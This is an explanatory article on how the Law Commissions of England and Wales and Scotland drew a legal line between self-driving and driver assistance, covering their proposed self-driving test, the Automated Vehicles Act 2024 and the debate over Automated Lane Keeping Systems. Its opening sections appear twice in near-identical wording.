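# How the Law Commissions separated self-driving from driver assistance and proposed limits on marketing

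## Why the Law Commissions wanted a legal line

Between 2018 and 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the statutory bodies that recommend law reform in Great Britain, reviewed the law on automated vehicles. These are vehicles that can drive themselves for at least part of a journey, with nobody controlling them or watching how they drive. The Commissions recommended a legal line between driver assistance, where a person still drives with the help of technology, and self-driving, where the person in the driving seat does not drive. After their report, Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

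The line between self-driving and driver assistance is hard to see from outside the car. Two cars may travel along a motorway at the same speed, each keeping to its lane and braking for the traffic ahead. The person behind the wheel of one must watch the road and answers for whatever goes wrong, while the person in the other may look away. The difference shows when something unusual happens and either the person or the car has to notice it.

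### The review

The request came from the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit that reports to the Secretary of State for Transport. Neither Commission had previously had to propose law for circumstances that mostly did not yet exist. The terms of reference did not cover whether automation is desirable. The Commissions published consultation papers in November 2018, October 2019 and December 2020, which drew 178, 109 and 117 written responses. Their summary of the final report gives the total as 404, along with more than 350 meetings. The final report, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022), appeared on 26 January 2022, ten months after the planned end of the project.

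Nicholas Paines KC (then QC) was the Public Law Commissioner for England and Wales throughout. The government notice *Appointment of a Law Commissioner* dates his first five-year term from 18 November 2013 and puts him in charge of the Commission's public law work. The Law Commission later announced a second term, to run until 2023, and its notice of his replacement gives Alison Young's start date as 18 March 2024. Paines was one of ten commissioners across the two bodies when they agreed the report, so its positions are the Commissions' rather than his own. When the report was published, he said in the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, "We have an unprecedented opportunity to promote public acceptance of automated vehicles". He linked that opportunity to the safety recommendations and to clearer legal liability, and added that accessibility,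 especially for older and disabled people, could be prioritised from the start.

### The engineers' levels

Much of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that publishes a widely used taxonomy of driving automation. The taxonomy is based on the dynamic driving task, the real-time work of driving. This task includes steering, accelerating and braking, as well as detecting and responding to objects and events, such as a red light or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Driver assistance may steer and control speed very well, but it cannot respond to all road conditions, so a driver has to. An automated driving system is hardware and software that can perform the whole task on a sustained basis, though perhaps only in set conditions, such as on motorways or in dry weather.

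SAE grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The argument over the legal line turns on three of the levels:

- At Level 2 the vehicle controls both steering and speed, but the driver must monitor the road throughout. This is driver assistance.
- At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task, and the person in the driving seat need not monitor the road. That person must still respond when the system asks them to take over, or when the vehicle suffers an evident failure such as a burst tyre.
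- At Level 4 the system does not depend on that response. If nobody takes over, it brings the vehicle to what SAE calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

The Commissions decided against writing one of these levels into statute, mainly because a level records what the designer intended the feature to do. SAE says that it is "not possible to describe or specify a complete test" that would verify a feature's level, and it calls its taxonomy technical rather than legal. The levels still work as a common language for engineers, but if criminal law relied on them, a manufacturer's account of its own aims could settle whether a motorist was liable for running a red light. The Commissions wanted a regulator to check whether the feature was in fact safe enough to drive unwatched.

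The levels also lack a clear boundary where a lawyer would most need one, between Level 3 and Level 4. In principle, a Level 4 system differs because it can reach a minimal risk condition without human help. But SAE's definition of that condition includes a stop in the vehicle's current path, which can look much like the emergency stop a vehicle makes when its driving system has failed altogether. Some Level 3 systems can reach a minimal risk condition in limited circumstances, and a Level 4 system may fall back on the cruder emergency stop after a rare, catastrophic failure. The Commissions also found that people working in the field disagreed about what each level covered. In the summary of their first consultation paper, they had already called the levels "merely guides" and reported the nickname "mushy middle" for Level 3.

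### The definition already on the statute book

The legal starting point was the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which requires the Secretary of State to list vehicles that the minister considers capable of "safely driving themselves" in at least some circumstances. Under section 8(1)(a), a vehicle is "driving itself" when it is "operating in a mode in which it is not being controlled" by an individual and "does not need to be monitored" by one. "Individual" means a human being, not a company.

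Parliament wrote that definition for insurance claims. The Commissions proposed in 2018 to carry it over into criminal law, and in 2022 they still thought it broadly correct, but the meanings of "safely" and "monitored" remained open to argument. According to the 2018 summary, the government had at first indicated that a vehicle would have to reach a minimal risk condition to be listed, which in effect meant Level 4 or above. The Commissions eventually dropped any link to these engineering criteria and based their test on whether the feature drives safely and legally with nobody monitoring it.

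### Why the line had to be sharp

The Commissions accepted that automation is a continuum, and that a very good assistance feature may look much like a self-driving one. They argued for a sharp legal line because people, they wrote, "either pay attention or they do not". Someone who has been told they may turn away from the road cannot fairly be blamed for missing a hazard on it. So there has to be an identifiable point at which the duty to watch ends and responsibility for the driving passes to somebody else.

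The premise about attention is too strong if taken literally, because attention drifts and a driver can be half-watching. But I doubt the argument depends on the literal version.

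## Why the Law Commissions wanted a legal line

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission are the statutory bodies that recommend law reform in Great Britain. Between 2018 and 2022 they reviewed the law on automated vehicles, meaning vehicles that can drive themselves for at least part of a journey with nobody controlling or monitoring them. The Commissions recommended a legal line between driver assistance, where a person still drives with the help of technology, and self-driving, where the person in the driving seat is not driving. After their report, Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

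The line between driver assistance and self-driving is hard to see from outside the car. Two cars may travel along a motorway at the same speed, each keeping to its lane and braking for the traffic ahead. But the person behind the wheel of one must watch the road and is responsible for whatever goes wrong, while the person in the other may look away. The difference becomes visible only when something unusual happens and either the person or the system has to notice it.

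### The review

The request came from the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit that reports to the Secretary of State for Transport. Neither Commission had previously had to propose law for circumstances that mostly did not yet exist, and the terms of reference excluded the question of whether automation is desirable. The first consultation paper, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2018), came out in November 2018 and set a three-year timetable for the project, ending in March 2021. Two more papers followed, in October 2019 and December 2020. The three papers drew 404 written responses (178, 109 and 117), and the Commissions also held more than 350 meetings, according to their summary of the final report. The final report, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022), appeared on 26 January 2022.

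Nicholas Paines KC (then QC) was the Public Law Commissioner for England and Wales throughout the project. The government notice *Appointment of a Law Commissioner* dates his first five-year term from 18 November 2013. The Law Commission later announced a second term, to run until 2023, and its notice of his replacement gives Alison Young's start date as 18 March 2024. Paines was one of ten commissioners across the two bodies when they agreed the report, so its positions are the Commissions' joint positions. On publication, he said in the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, "We have an unprecedented opportunity to promote public acceptance of automated vehicles". He linked this opportunity to the safety recommendations and clearer legal liability, and added that accessibility, especially for older and disabled people, could be prioritised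 from the outset.

### The engineers' levels

Much of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that publishes a widely used taxonomy of driving automation. Its basic concept is the dynamic driving task, the real-time work of driving. This includes steering, accelerating and braking, as well as detecting and responding to objects and events, such as a red light or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Driver assistance may handle steering and speed very well, but it cannot respond to all road conditions, so a driver has to. An automated driving system is hardware and software that can perform the whole task on a sustained basis, though perhaps only in set conditions, such as on motorways or in daylight.

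SAE grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The argument over the legal line turns on three of the levels:

- At Level 2 the vehicle controls both steering and speed, but the driver must monitor the road throughout. This is driver assistance.
- At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task, and the person in the driving seat need not monitor the road. That person must still respond when the system asks them to take over, or when the vehicle suffers an evident failure such as a burst tyre.
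- At Level 4 safety does not depend on that response. If nobody takes over, the system brings the vehicle to what SAE calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

The Commissions declined to write one of these levels into statute because a level records what the designer intended the feature to do. SAE says that it is "not possible to describe or specify a complete test" that would verify a feature's level, and it calls its taxonomy technical rather than legal. Defining a feature by its designer's intent is acceptable in a common language for engineers, but it would be strange in criminal law, because a manufacturer's account of its own aims could then settle whether a motorist was liable for running a red light. The Commissions wanted a regulator to check whether the feature was in fact safe enough to drive unwatched.

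The boundaries between the levels are also unclear where a lawyer would most need precision. SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition includes a stop in the vehicle's current path, which can look much like the emergency stop a vehicle makes when its driving system has failed completely. Some Level 3 systems can reach a minimal risk condition in limited circumstances, and a Level 4 system may resort to the cruder emergency stop after a rare, catastrophic failure. The Commissions also found that people working in the field disagreed about what each level covered. They had already called the levels "merely guides" in the summary of their first consultation paper, where they also noted that Level 3 had been nicknamed the "mushy middle".

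### The definition already on the statute book

The legal starting point was the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which requires the Secretary of State to list vehicles that are, in the minister's opinion, capable of "safely driving themselves" in at least some circumstances. Under section 8(1)(a), a vehicle is "driving itself" when it is "operating in a mode in which it is not being controlled" by an individual and "does not need to be monitored" by one. "Individual" here means a human being, not a company.

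Parliament wrote that definition for civil claims after accidents. In 2018 the Commissions proposed using it in criminal law too, and in 2022 they still thought it broadly correct, though the meanings of "safely" and "monitored" were open to argument. The government had at first interpreted it in engineering terms. According to the summary of the first paper, it had indicated that a vehicle would have to be able to reach a minimal risk condition before it could be listed, which in effect meant Level 4 or above. The Commissions' eventual test is whether the feature drives safely and legally with nobody monitoring it, and is not tied to a level.

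### Why the line had to be sharp

The Commissions accepted that automation is a continuum, and that a very good assistance feature may look much like a self-driving one. They still wanted a sharp line because people, they wrote, "either pay attention or they do not". Once the law lets someone stop watching the road, it is unfair to blame them for missing a hazard. So there has to be an identifiable point at which the duty to watch ends and responsibility for the driving passes to somebody else.

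The argument probably holds even though its premise about attention is too strong if taken literally. Attention drifts, and a driver can be half-watching. But a court has to decide whether a particular driver had a duty to see the red light, and a duty to half-watch would be nearly impossible to apply, or to explain to someone buying a car.

Many of those who answered the consultations wanted a clear line for a related reason, which they called the "problem of passivity": people find it harder to monitor a task than to do it. The Commissions had gathered the research on this in an appendix to their first consultation paper. People become complacent and check a system less often the longer it runs without trouble, and the Commissions named this as a factor in several aviation accidents since the 1980s and in a car crash in 2016. Pilots' skill at manual flying depends on their recent flying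 experience, not on their general experience and training. People also lose track of what the machine is doing. In a 2018 on-road study, Banks and colleagues often saw drivers who believed the automation was on when it was off.

The appendix seldom gives sample sizes, and much of its evidence comes from studies of pilots. The Commissions pointed out that most pilots, unlike most motorists, are professionals, and that drivers need to take evasive action more often and with less time to spare. Both differences suggest that motorists would cope worse than pilots. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly reliable, but these studies don't show how large it would be on a British motorway.

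The research counts at least as heavily against good driver assistance as it does against Level 3, because a Level 2 driver has to keep watching, which people do badly, and a smoother system makes it harder. Respondents to the third consultation cited the worst case, a system that fails often enough to be dangerous but too rarely to keep its supervisor alert. A legal line does not solve that problem, but it does keep the law from making the same demand of people using self-driving features. The Commissions thought it should also give manufacturers a commercial reason to build vehicles that are safe without a person watching. For drivers who still have to watch, they proposed two criminal offences aimed at misleading marketing.

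### What changes on the other side

If a car runs a red light with only driver assistance on, the driver has committed an offence. Under the Commissions' scheme, if the car was using a feature that a regulator had authorised as self-driving, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for offences that arise from the driving itself, from speeding to dangerous driving. The matter goes instead to a regulator and to the Authorised Self-Driving Entity, the manufacturer or developer that put the vehicle forward for authorisation. The regulator investigates and tries to prevent a repeat, using sanctions that range from warnings and civil penalties to suspending the authorisation.

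If the car also hits someone, the insurer compensates the victim directly under the 2018 Act, and the victim does not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

The immunity has limits. A user-in-charge must be qualified and fit to drive, and keeps the duties unrelated to steering or watching the road, such as insuring the car, securing its load and making sure children wear seat belts. They may also have to take over when the vehicle issues a transition demand, an alert that gives them a set period to resume driving. In 2018 the Commissions suggested that the user-in-charge should become a driver again only on confirming the handover, and should not have to take over a moving vehicle at short notice to keep it safe. By 2022, however, they proposed ending the immunity when the transition period ran out, whether or not the person had taken control, subject to a defence where the automated system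 had caused the problem. A person who was entitled to look away could therefore become liable again without touching the wheel, so the quality of the alert matters a great deal.

Some vehicles would need no user-in-charge at all. Everyone inside would be a passenger, and a licensed operator would oversee the journey.

### What drivers believe

A legal line between self-driving and driver assistance protects people only if they know which category their car falls into. The best-known evidence from the time of the review is a survey that Thatcham Research, a British motor insurers' research centre, commissioned with the safety bodies Euro NCAP and Global NCAP. In October 2018, the polling company Opinion Matters questioned 1,567 car owners online in China, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the UK and the US. Thatcham Research's *Automated Driving hype is dangerously confusing drivers, study reveals*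 reported that 71% of all respondents, and 53% of those in the UK, believed they could already buy a car that drives itself. It also reported that 18% of British motorists thought a car marketed as steering, braking and accelerating automatically would let them "sit back and relax", and that 11% of all respondents said they would be tempted to nap while using an assistance system.

No such car was on sale. Euro NCAP's *#TestingAutomation* (2018), published alongside the survey, described track tests of ten models with motorway assistance. When another car cut in sharply, or swerved away to reveal a stopped vehicle, none of the systems could help, and only an alert driver who braked or steered could avoid a crash.

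The 71% is hard to interpret because "a car that can drive itself" is a loose phrase, and some owners may have had lane-keeping on a motorway in mind. A separate Thatcham survey of UK drivers avoided this ambiguity. According to the IET's *Confused UK drivers believe they can buy a fully autonomous car today*, the question specified a car that drives completely autonomously, as safely as a competent human, and lets the driver's hands leave the wheel. Just over half still said yes. Owning the technology doesn't seem to clear up the confusion either. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that 53% of users of General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating it as self-driving, against 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. These differences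 suggest that design matters, though the owners of the three systems also differ from one another.

The confusion appears to have lasted. *Evidence review exploring human factors advanced driver assistance systems* (Cretch, Spray and colleagues, 2026), published for the Department for Transport on 1 April 2026, examined research on Level 2 systems and found that drivers had a limited understanding of what the systems can do and of their own responsibilities. This is the most direct recent evidence on the point, but the review synthesised existing studies and did not repeat the 2018 poll, so it cannot show whether the 71% has fallen.

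Changing attitudes among American drivers make the gap matter more. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on a nationally representative annual survey, with 1,992 drivers in the latest year. Trust in Level 2 rose over the period and every measured concern about it fell, although 44% were still very or extremely concerned about over-reliance in 2025. The results are weak evidence of what drivers know, because the researchers first showed everyone a video explaining the levels and then excluded anyone who reported little or no understanding of them. Trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell while trust in Level 2 grew, so people treat the levels differently when they have just had the difference explained, but buyers in a showroom may not get that explanation.

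## The test a feature must pass to count as self-driving

In Recommendation 2 of their final report, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission proposed a test that a new regulator, the authorisation authority, would apply to each automated feature of a vehicle. The authority would have to find that the feature could control the vehicle "so as to drive safely and legally", even if nobody was monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. The recommendation also set conditions for handing driving back to a person, and ruled out relying on that person to notice problems without being prompted.

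### Safe with nobody watching

The test covers three kinds of monitoring. Monitoring the driving environment means looking out for traffic, signs and obstacles. Monitoring the vehicle means watching for faults, such as a failing brake. Monitoring the way it drives means checking that the automated system is working properly. SAE Level 3 leaves obvious vehicle faults to the person, but the Commissions wanted the system to do all three kinds of monitoring.

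In 2020 the Commissions suggested that a car could count as self-driving while remote staff monitored it on a screen, as long as those staff did not steer or brake. A significant minority of consultees found it odd to allow monitoring from a control room but not from the driving seat. Developers explained that remote assistants would respond to alerts, for instance by checking the cameras to see whether a car could safely mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle through. The Commissions then changed their position and applied the same test to remote staff as to a person in the driving seat.

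"Safely" was harder to define. In the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3: Analysis of responses* (2022), the insurer Direct Line called the phrase "safe enough" subjective, the Faculty of Advocates called it vague, and the developer Oxbotica said nobody could test it. The Commissions had offered three possible standards. Of the 89 respondents who commented, 24 preferred "safer than the average human driver", 22 preferred "as safe as a competent and careful human driver", five preferred a standard based on accidents that would be a human driver's fault, and 38 chose none of them. The Commissions concluded that how much risk the public should accept was a political question, and recommended that the Secretary of State publish a standard.

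A regulator could not simply measure a new vehicle against such a standard. The Commissions cited a RAND Corporation calculation for the United States that automated vehicles would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to establish a 20% reduction in the death rate at the 95% confidence level. The authority would therefore have to judge a safety case before launch. This is the developer's evidence, from roads, test tracks and simulation, that the system can handle the situations it is likely to meet. The authority could disregard very unlikely situations, such as a meteor strike.

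### Monitoring and receptivity

A person who has no duty to monitor may still have to be receptive, meaning able to notice an alert and act on it. The Commissions borrowed SAE's example of people noticing a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having monitored either. Similarly, someone could check email on the car's built-in screen and still respond to a transition demand.

Most consultees accepted this. Wendy Owen of Bangor University disagreed, saying that a vehicle is not entirely self-driving if the person has any role in the driving task. Of the 84 consultees who answered the question, 50 agreed with the Commissions and six disagreed, but the question covered several proposals, so the figures do not measure support for this one alone.

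Because a user-in-charge must remain receptive to a transition demand, the Commissions recommended making it an offence, at least initially, for them to sleep, use a handheld phone, or be in view of a screen that does not cut out when a transition demand begins. They expected ministers to relax these rules as evidence accumulated.

The fire alarm is a good analogy for noticing an alert, but less so for responding to it. A user-in-charge has to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing and then drive through it, while people who hear a fire alarm just have to leave the building.

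### What a transition demand must do

The Commissions set three conditions for the alert:

- It must give clear, multi-sensory signals.
- It must leave enough time for the person to regain awareness of the situation.
- There must be sufficient mitigation of the risk of injury or damage if the person does not take over.

The first condition mainly concerns drivers with hearing loss. Around one person in six in the UK has some hearing loss, which does not prevent them from driving. An alert that relied on sound would exclude many of them from using a self-driving feature, so the Commissions wanted alerts to use vibration as well as sound and light.

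The Law Commissions set no figure for the time a person needs to prepare, which depends on the traffic, the light, the person and what they were doing beforehand. Concerns about this time came from 28 respondents. HORIBA MIRA, an engineering consultancy, suggested a longer period for heavy rain than for a pedestrian on the motorway. A shorter period makes sense for the pedestrian, but it gives the person less time to prepare for the more dangerous situation.

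DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, argued that nobody could regain awareness within ten seconds without already watching the road to some extent, and that a system with such a short handover was really driver assistance. The reasoning seems sound whatever the right number of seconds is, because a feature depends on monitoring if only someone already paying some attention can take over in time. The Commissions left it to each developer to justify its transition period in the safety case, and to the authority to judge whether that period was long enough.

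A person can also take over by mistake. Highways England warned that someone who had completely disengaged might intervene unnecessarily and make matters worse. The Commissions recommended safeguards against this, such as ignoring a slight nudge of the steering wheel or checking where the person is looking.

### Events that come without an alert

Under Recommendation 2, a feature fails the test if its safety depends on the person responding to outside events without a transition demand. Other rules and proposals of the time expected more of the person:

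| Rule or proposal | What the person had to respond to without an alert |
| --- | --- |
| SAE Level 3 | Evident vehicle failures, such as a tyre blow-out |
| German law | "Obvious circumstances" showing that the conditions for using the system no longer held |
| French law | Orders to stop, traffic officers' instructions and emergency vehicles |
| Australia's National Transport Commission (proposal, 2021) | Mechanical failure and emergency vehicles |
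| The Commissions (proposal, 2022) | Nothing that forms part of the driving task |

SAE assumes that a person will feel a tyre blow-out, switch on the hazard lights and steer to the side of the road. The Commissions thought this unrealistic. Even attentive drivers tend to panic and brake hard, and someone looking up from another activity would probably do worse. Crashes involving blow-outs killed 612 people in the United States in 2019. The Commissions judged that an automated system would do better, though the death toll alone does not establish this.

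German law let drivers turn their attention away but required them to stay *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. When the Bundesrat, the upper house, debated the law, speakers gave important road signs and bad weather as examples of obvious circumstances. The Commissions replied that someone who was not concentrating would be unlikely to notice a road sign or that the car was disobeying it. The French rule required the person to take back control immediately, apparently on the assumption that they would hear a siren, though they might be deaf or playing loud music. The Australian proposal allowed some leeway by asking for a response without "undue delay", but the Commissions thought this too uncertain a basis for serious criminal liability.

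More broadly, the Commissions worried that such lists might reflect what the technology could not do, with little regard for what an inattentive person could notice. That person would then be blamed for the system's limitations. Under the Commissions' test, a feature that cannot cope with a flood or an ambulance has to recognise the problem itself and issue a transition demand in time. They applied the same reasoning to minor collisions, which a distracted person may not feel.

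The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, a trade body, pointed out that a small cabin fire might not affect the driving system and so would trigger no alert, but anyone inside would smell the smoke and should act. The Commissions accepted this, reasoning that responding to a fire is not part of the dynamic driving task. Their answer is incomplete because the person in the Society's example takes the wheel and pulls over, which is driving. But the rule probably still holds, since it limits what a developer may rely on and does not stop a person from doing more.

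The test does not match any SAE level. It is stricter than Level 3 on evident failures, but more permissive than Level 4 in that the safety case may rely on a person to respond to a clear and timely transition demand.

### When nobody takes over

Relying on a person to take over drew the strongest objections. A substantial minority of consultees, including Transport for London, Cycling UK and the insurer AXA UK, thought that no vehicle should count as self-driving unless it could at least stop outside live traffic after a failed handover. The law firm BLM rejected a gradual stop in lane as inadequate, and the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, suggested that the car might drive itself to the next motorway exit or service area. Mobileye, a driving-technology company owned by Intel, went further and argued that the person should take over only once the vehicle had reached a minimal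 risk condition, which would rule out relying on handovers at speed.

The Commissions declined to always require a stop outside live traffic. They said this would demand more of a machine than of a human driver on motorways where every lane carries traffic, and might delay self-driving for too long. In their July 2021 summary of the responses, they had also said that even an extremely capable system may have no completely safe place to stop. They expected at least a controlled stop in lane with the hazard lights flashing. Regulators could ask for more, and developers would have to disclose how likely users were to miss a transition demand.

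This is a good argument against requiring every car to leave the traffic in all cases, but a weaker one against requiring a car to pull over when there is somewhere to do so. The Commissions left that second requirement to regulators. Their other safeguard was to make the person legally responsible for the driving once the transition period ended. That gives people a reason to respond to the alert, but it does not protect the driver of a lorry approaching a stationary car. How dangerous the minimum would be depends heavily on how often people miss the alert, and the Commissions were relying on developers for data they had yet to provide.

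### Approval, then authorisation

The Commissions separated the technical approval of a vehicle from the decision to treat one of its features as self-driving. A manufacturer could get its automated system approved under international rules from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) or under a new domestic scheme. Either way, the whole vehicle would also need approval for use in Great Britain.

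Authorisation would come second. The authority would assess each feature separately and state whether it needed a user-in-charge. A car might therefore have one feature that drives it on motorways and another that only assists the driver in towns. The authority would also check that the company applying had the reputation and money to keep the vehicle safe throughout its life.

There are two stages because vehicle standards are largely international, while the law on who is responsible for driving is mostly domestic. Treaties oblige the UK to respect certain approvals from elsewhere, but the Commissions did not want those approvals to determine whether a person on a British road could stop watching it.

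Ford's BlueCruise, for example, fails the test. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways while the car steers and controls its speed, but they must keep their eyes on the road. Because the system relies on that supervision, it is driver assistance, and the person behind the wheel is still the driver even with their hands off it. A long record of trouble-free journeys would not change this unless Ford could show that the car would have been safe with nobody watching.

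A product's name does not affect whether it counts as self-driving either. In *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, Salisbury (November 2026) reported that Tesla had renamed its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in Europe. If the driver must supervise the system, it is driver assistance under either name.

### The test Parliament enacted

Parliament kept the substance of the recommendation in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, but changed much of the wording:

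| Element | Recommendation 2 | 2024 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intention | Not mentioned | The vehicle is "designed or adapted with the intention" that a feature will let it "travel autonomously" |
| Capability | The feature "can control the vehicle so as to drive safely and legally" | The vehicle is capable of travelling autonomously, "by means of that feature, safely and legally" |
| Monitoring | No individual is monitoring "the driving environment, the vehicle or the way that it drives" | Nobody is watching the vehicle or the area around it "with a view to immediate intervention" |
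| "Safely" | Left to a published standard | "an acceptably safe standard" |
| "Legally" | Not defined | "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction" |
| Handover | Conditions form part of the test | Separate authorisation requirements, in section 7 |
| Events without an alert | Developers may not rely on a person's response | No equivalent in section 1 |

The first row makes the test depend on the designer's intention, which the Commissions had disliked about the SAE levels. This is less of a problem here, because a manufacturer must also satisfy the Secretary of State, who decides on authorisation under the Act, that the vehicle can do what its designers intended. BlueCruise would fail this first requirement, because Ford designed it for a driver who watches the road.

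The change to the monitoring phrase matters more. The Act drops "the way that it drives", though watching the vehicle presumably includes watching how it drives. It also adds a reference to immediate intervention, so only someone watching in order to step in at once counts as monitoring. This fits the distinction developers had drawn between a remote supervisor ready to take over and an assistant who answers a query from the car.

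The Act is less clear about sirens. A person can hear an ambulance without monitoring anything, just as they can hear a fire alarm, so a rule like the French one might be compatible with the Act's definition of autonomous travel. The Commissions had closed that gap with an express prohibition. Under the Act, the protection would have to come from the requirement to travel safely and legally, or from the detailed authorisation requirements that ministers have yet to make.

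Section 7 covers the Commissions' conditions for handovers. Anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge must be able to perceive the demand to take over, with particular regard to disabled people, and the transition period must give them enough time to prepare and take control. The vehicle must keep driving itself safely and legally in the meantime, and must "deal safely" with a failure to respond, which leaves open whether stopping in lane is good enough. Ministers need only secure these aims so far as they consider "reasonably practicable".

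Parliament set a more specific safety standard than the Commissions did. Section 2 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles that aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall. The careful and competent driver was the most demanding of the three standards in the 2020 consultation. The average driver is an easier standard to meet because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

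The UK government's *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026) proposed that self-driving vehicles need only match careful and competent human drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had thought this standard too low for machines. The government replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that setting one would probably delay deployment. It proposed to assess behaviours such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, which examiners can observe before a vehicle has driven billions of miles. It left the safety of handovers of control to other parts of the framework.

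According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the government did not think driving without human monitoring needed its own safety principle. Section 1 already makes it part of the test, so leaving it out of the principles should not weaken the requirement.

### What is in force

The self-driving test was not yet in operation in late 2026. The official online text of the Act, up to date to 12 June 2026, still labelled Part 1, which contains the test, "prospective". Section 2 prevents ministers from authorising any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles. The consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, and the UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) gave 2027 as the year for laying the final version before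 Parliament. No vehicle has therefore been authorised under the Act. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expected the authorisation regime to follow in the second half of 2027.

Some other parts of the Act are already in force. Vehicle-tampering offences have covered self-driving equipment and software since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that most of Part 5, which creates permits for automated passenger services, followed on 15 May. The restrictions on marketing terms take effect on 7 January 2027, before any vehicle can be authorised under the Act.

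Uber and the British developer Wayve launched London's first commercial service with self-driving technology on 3 September 2026, without using the new permits. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Transport for London had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible even while the software drives.

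## Whether Automated Lane Keeping Systems count as self-driving

An Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS) steers a car and controls its speed within one motorway lane for extended periods. UN Regulation 157, which contains the UNECE's technical rules for these systems, took effect in the UK and 53 other contracting parties in January 2021, while the Commissions were still developing their test for self-driving. The British government expected cars that met the rules to count as "driving themselves" under the 2018 Act, but insurers regarded the technology as driver assistance. The Commissions left the question open, saying that international approval did not settle it and that Great Britain should decide it nationally, vehicle by vehicle.

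### What Regulation 157 required

The first version of the regulation covered cars and vans at up to 60 km/h (37 mph), which on a motorway means congested traffic. Drivers could use the system only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The car had to stay in its lane, even if leaving it would have avoided a collision. At 60 km/h in good weather, it had to keep at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front, but the regulation set no minimum distance for rain, wind or ice.

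The person had to stay in the driving seat with their belt fastened. According to *Safe performance of other activities in conditionally automated vehicles*, a review by the research company TRL (Kinnear, Stuttard and colleagues, 2020), the system had to check every 30 seconds that the person was available, using at least two signs such as blink rate and hand position. If the person seemed unavailable, the car gave a warning, and after 15 seconds without a response it issued a transition demand.

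Motorway exits, roadworks, bad weather and system failures could also trigger a transition demand. The car then switched off its screen, the warnings escalated within four seconds, and the person had at least ten seconds to take over. If they did nothing, the car slowed to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. After a severe failure, the car could begin stopping immediately.

At 60 km/h, a car covers about 167 metres in ten seconds. The system has to drive that distance safely by itself because the person may not be ready to take over until the end of it. A later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h, at which a car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds.

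### The insurers' objections

The government issued a call for evidence in August 2020 and proposed two tests for deciding whether a vehicle drives itself. Under the control test, no individual may be controlling the speed or the steering. Under the monitoring test, the vehicle must be able to do five things with nobody watching:

- comply with traffic rules
- avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid
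- treat other road users with reasonable consideration
- avoid putting itself where it would cause a collision
- recognise when it is outside the conditions it was designed for.

Officials matched each criterion to a provision of Regulation 157 and concluded provisionally that ALKS passed. The Faculty of Advocates replied that this did not appear to be an assessment, because officials had chosen provisions that seemed relevant to the criteria. The criticism seems fair, since officials had compared one set of written requirements with another. No manufacturer had an approved system to test.

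Thatcham Research's *Government urged to revise Automated Lane Keeping System plans* (2020), issued jointly with the Association of British Insurers (ABI), said that ALKS met only two of the 12 principles for safe automation the two bodies had published in 2019. It described three situations that an attentive driver would handle better. The system might not detect debris in the road, and it could not change lane to avoid someone stepping out of a broken-down car. It might also drive along a lane closed by a red X, or stop under the sign and create a new hazard. Thatcham added that current sensors could interpret the road up to about 120 metres ahead, giving four seconds' warning at motorway speed, but studies suggested that a driver needed more than 15 seconds to re-engage.

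These figures apply to 70 mph, a speed the government was then considering but the regulation did not yet allow. At 60 km/h, 120 metres gives about seven seconds. The calculation also assumes that the person has to avoid the hazard, but the regulation required the system to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. The debris example is harder to answer, because approval tests placed an object in different positions across the lane but did not have to use a variety of objects. Manufacturers therefore largely decided how a car should distinguish a plastic bag from a breeze block.

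TransportXtra's *Government paves way for self-driving vehicles on UK roads* reported in 2021 that Thatcham's research director, Matthew Avery, also made a broader argument that ALKS were assisted driving systems because "they rely on the driver to take back control". The Commissions did not accept this as a general rule, because they thought a person could respond to an alert without having watched the road. The insurers' case therefore depends on whether the systems could handle the driving until somebody took over.

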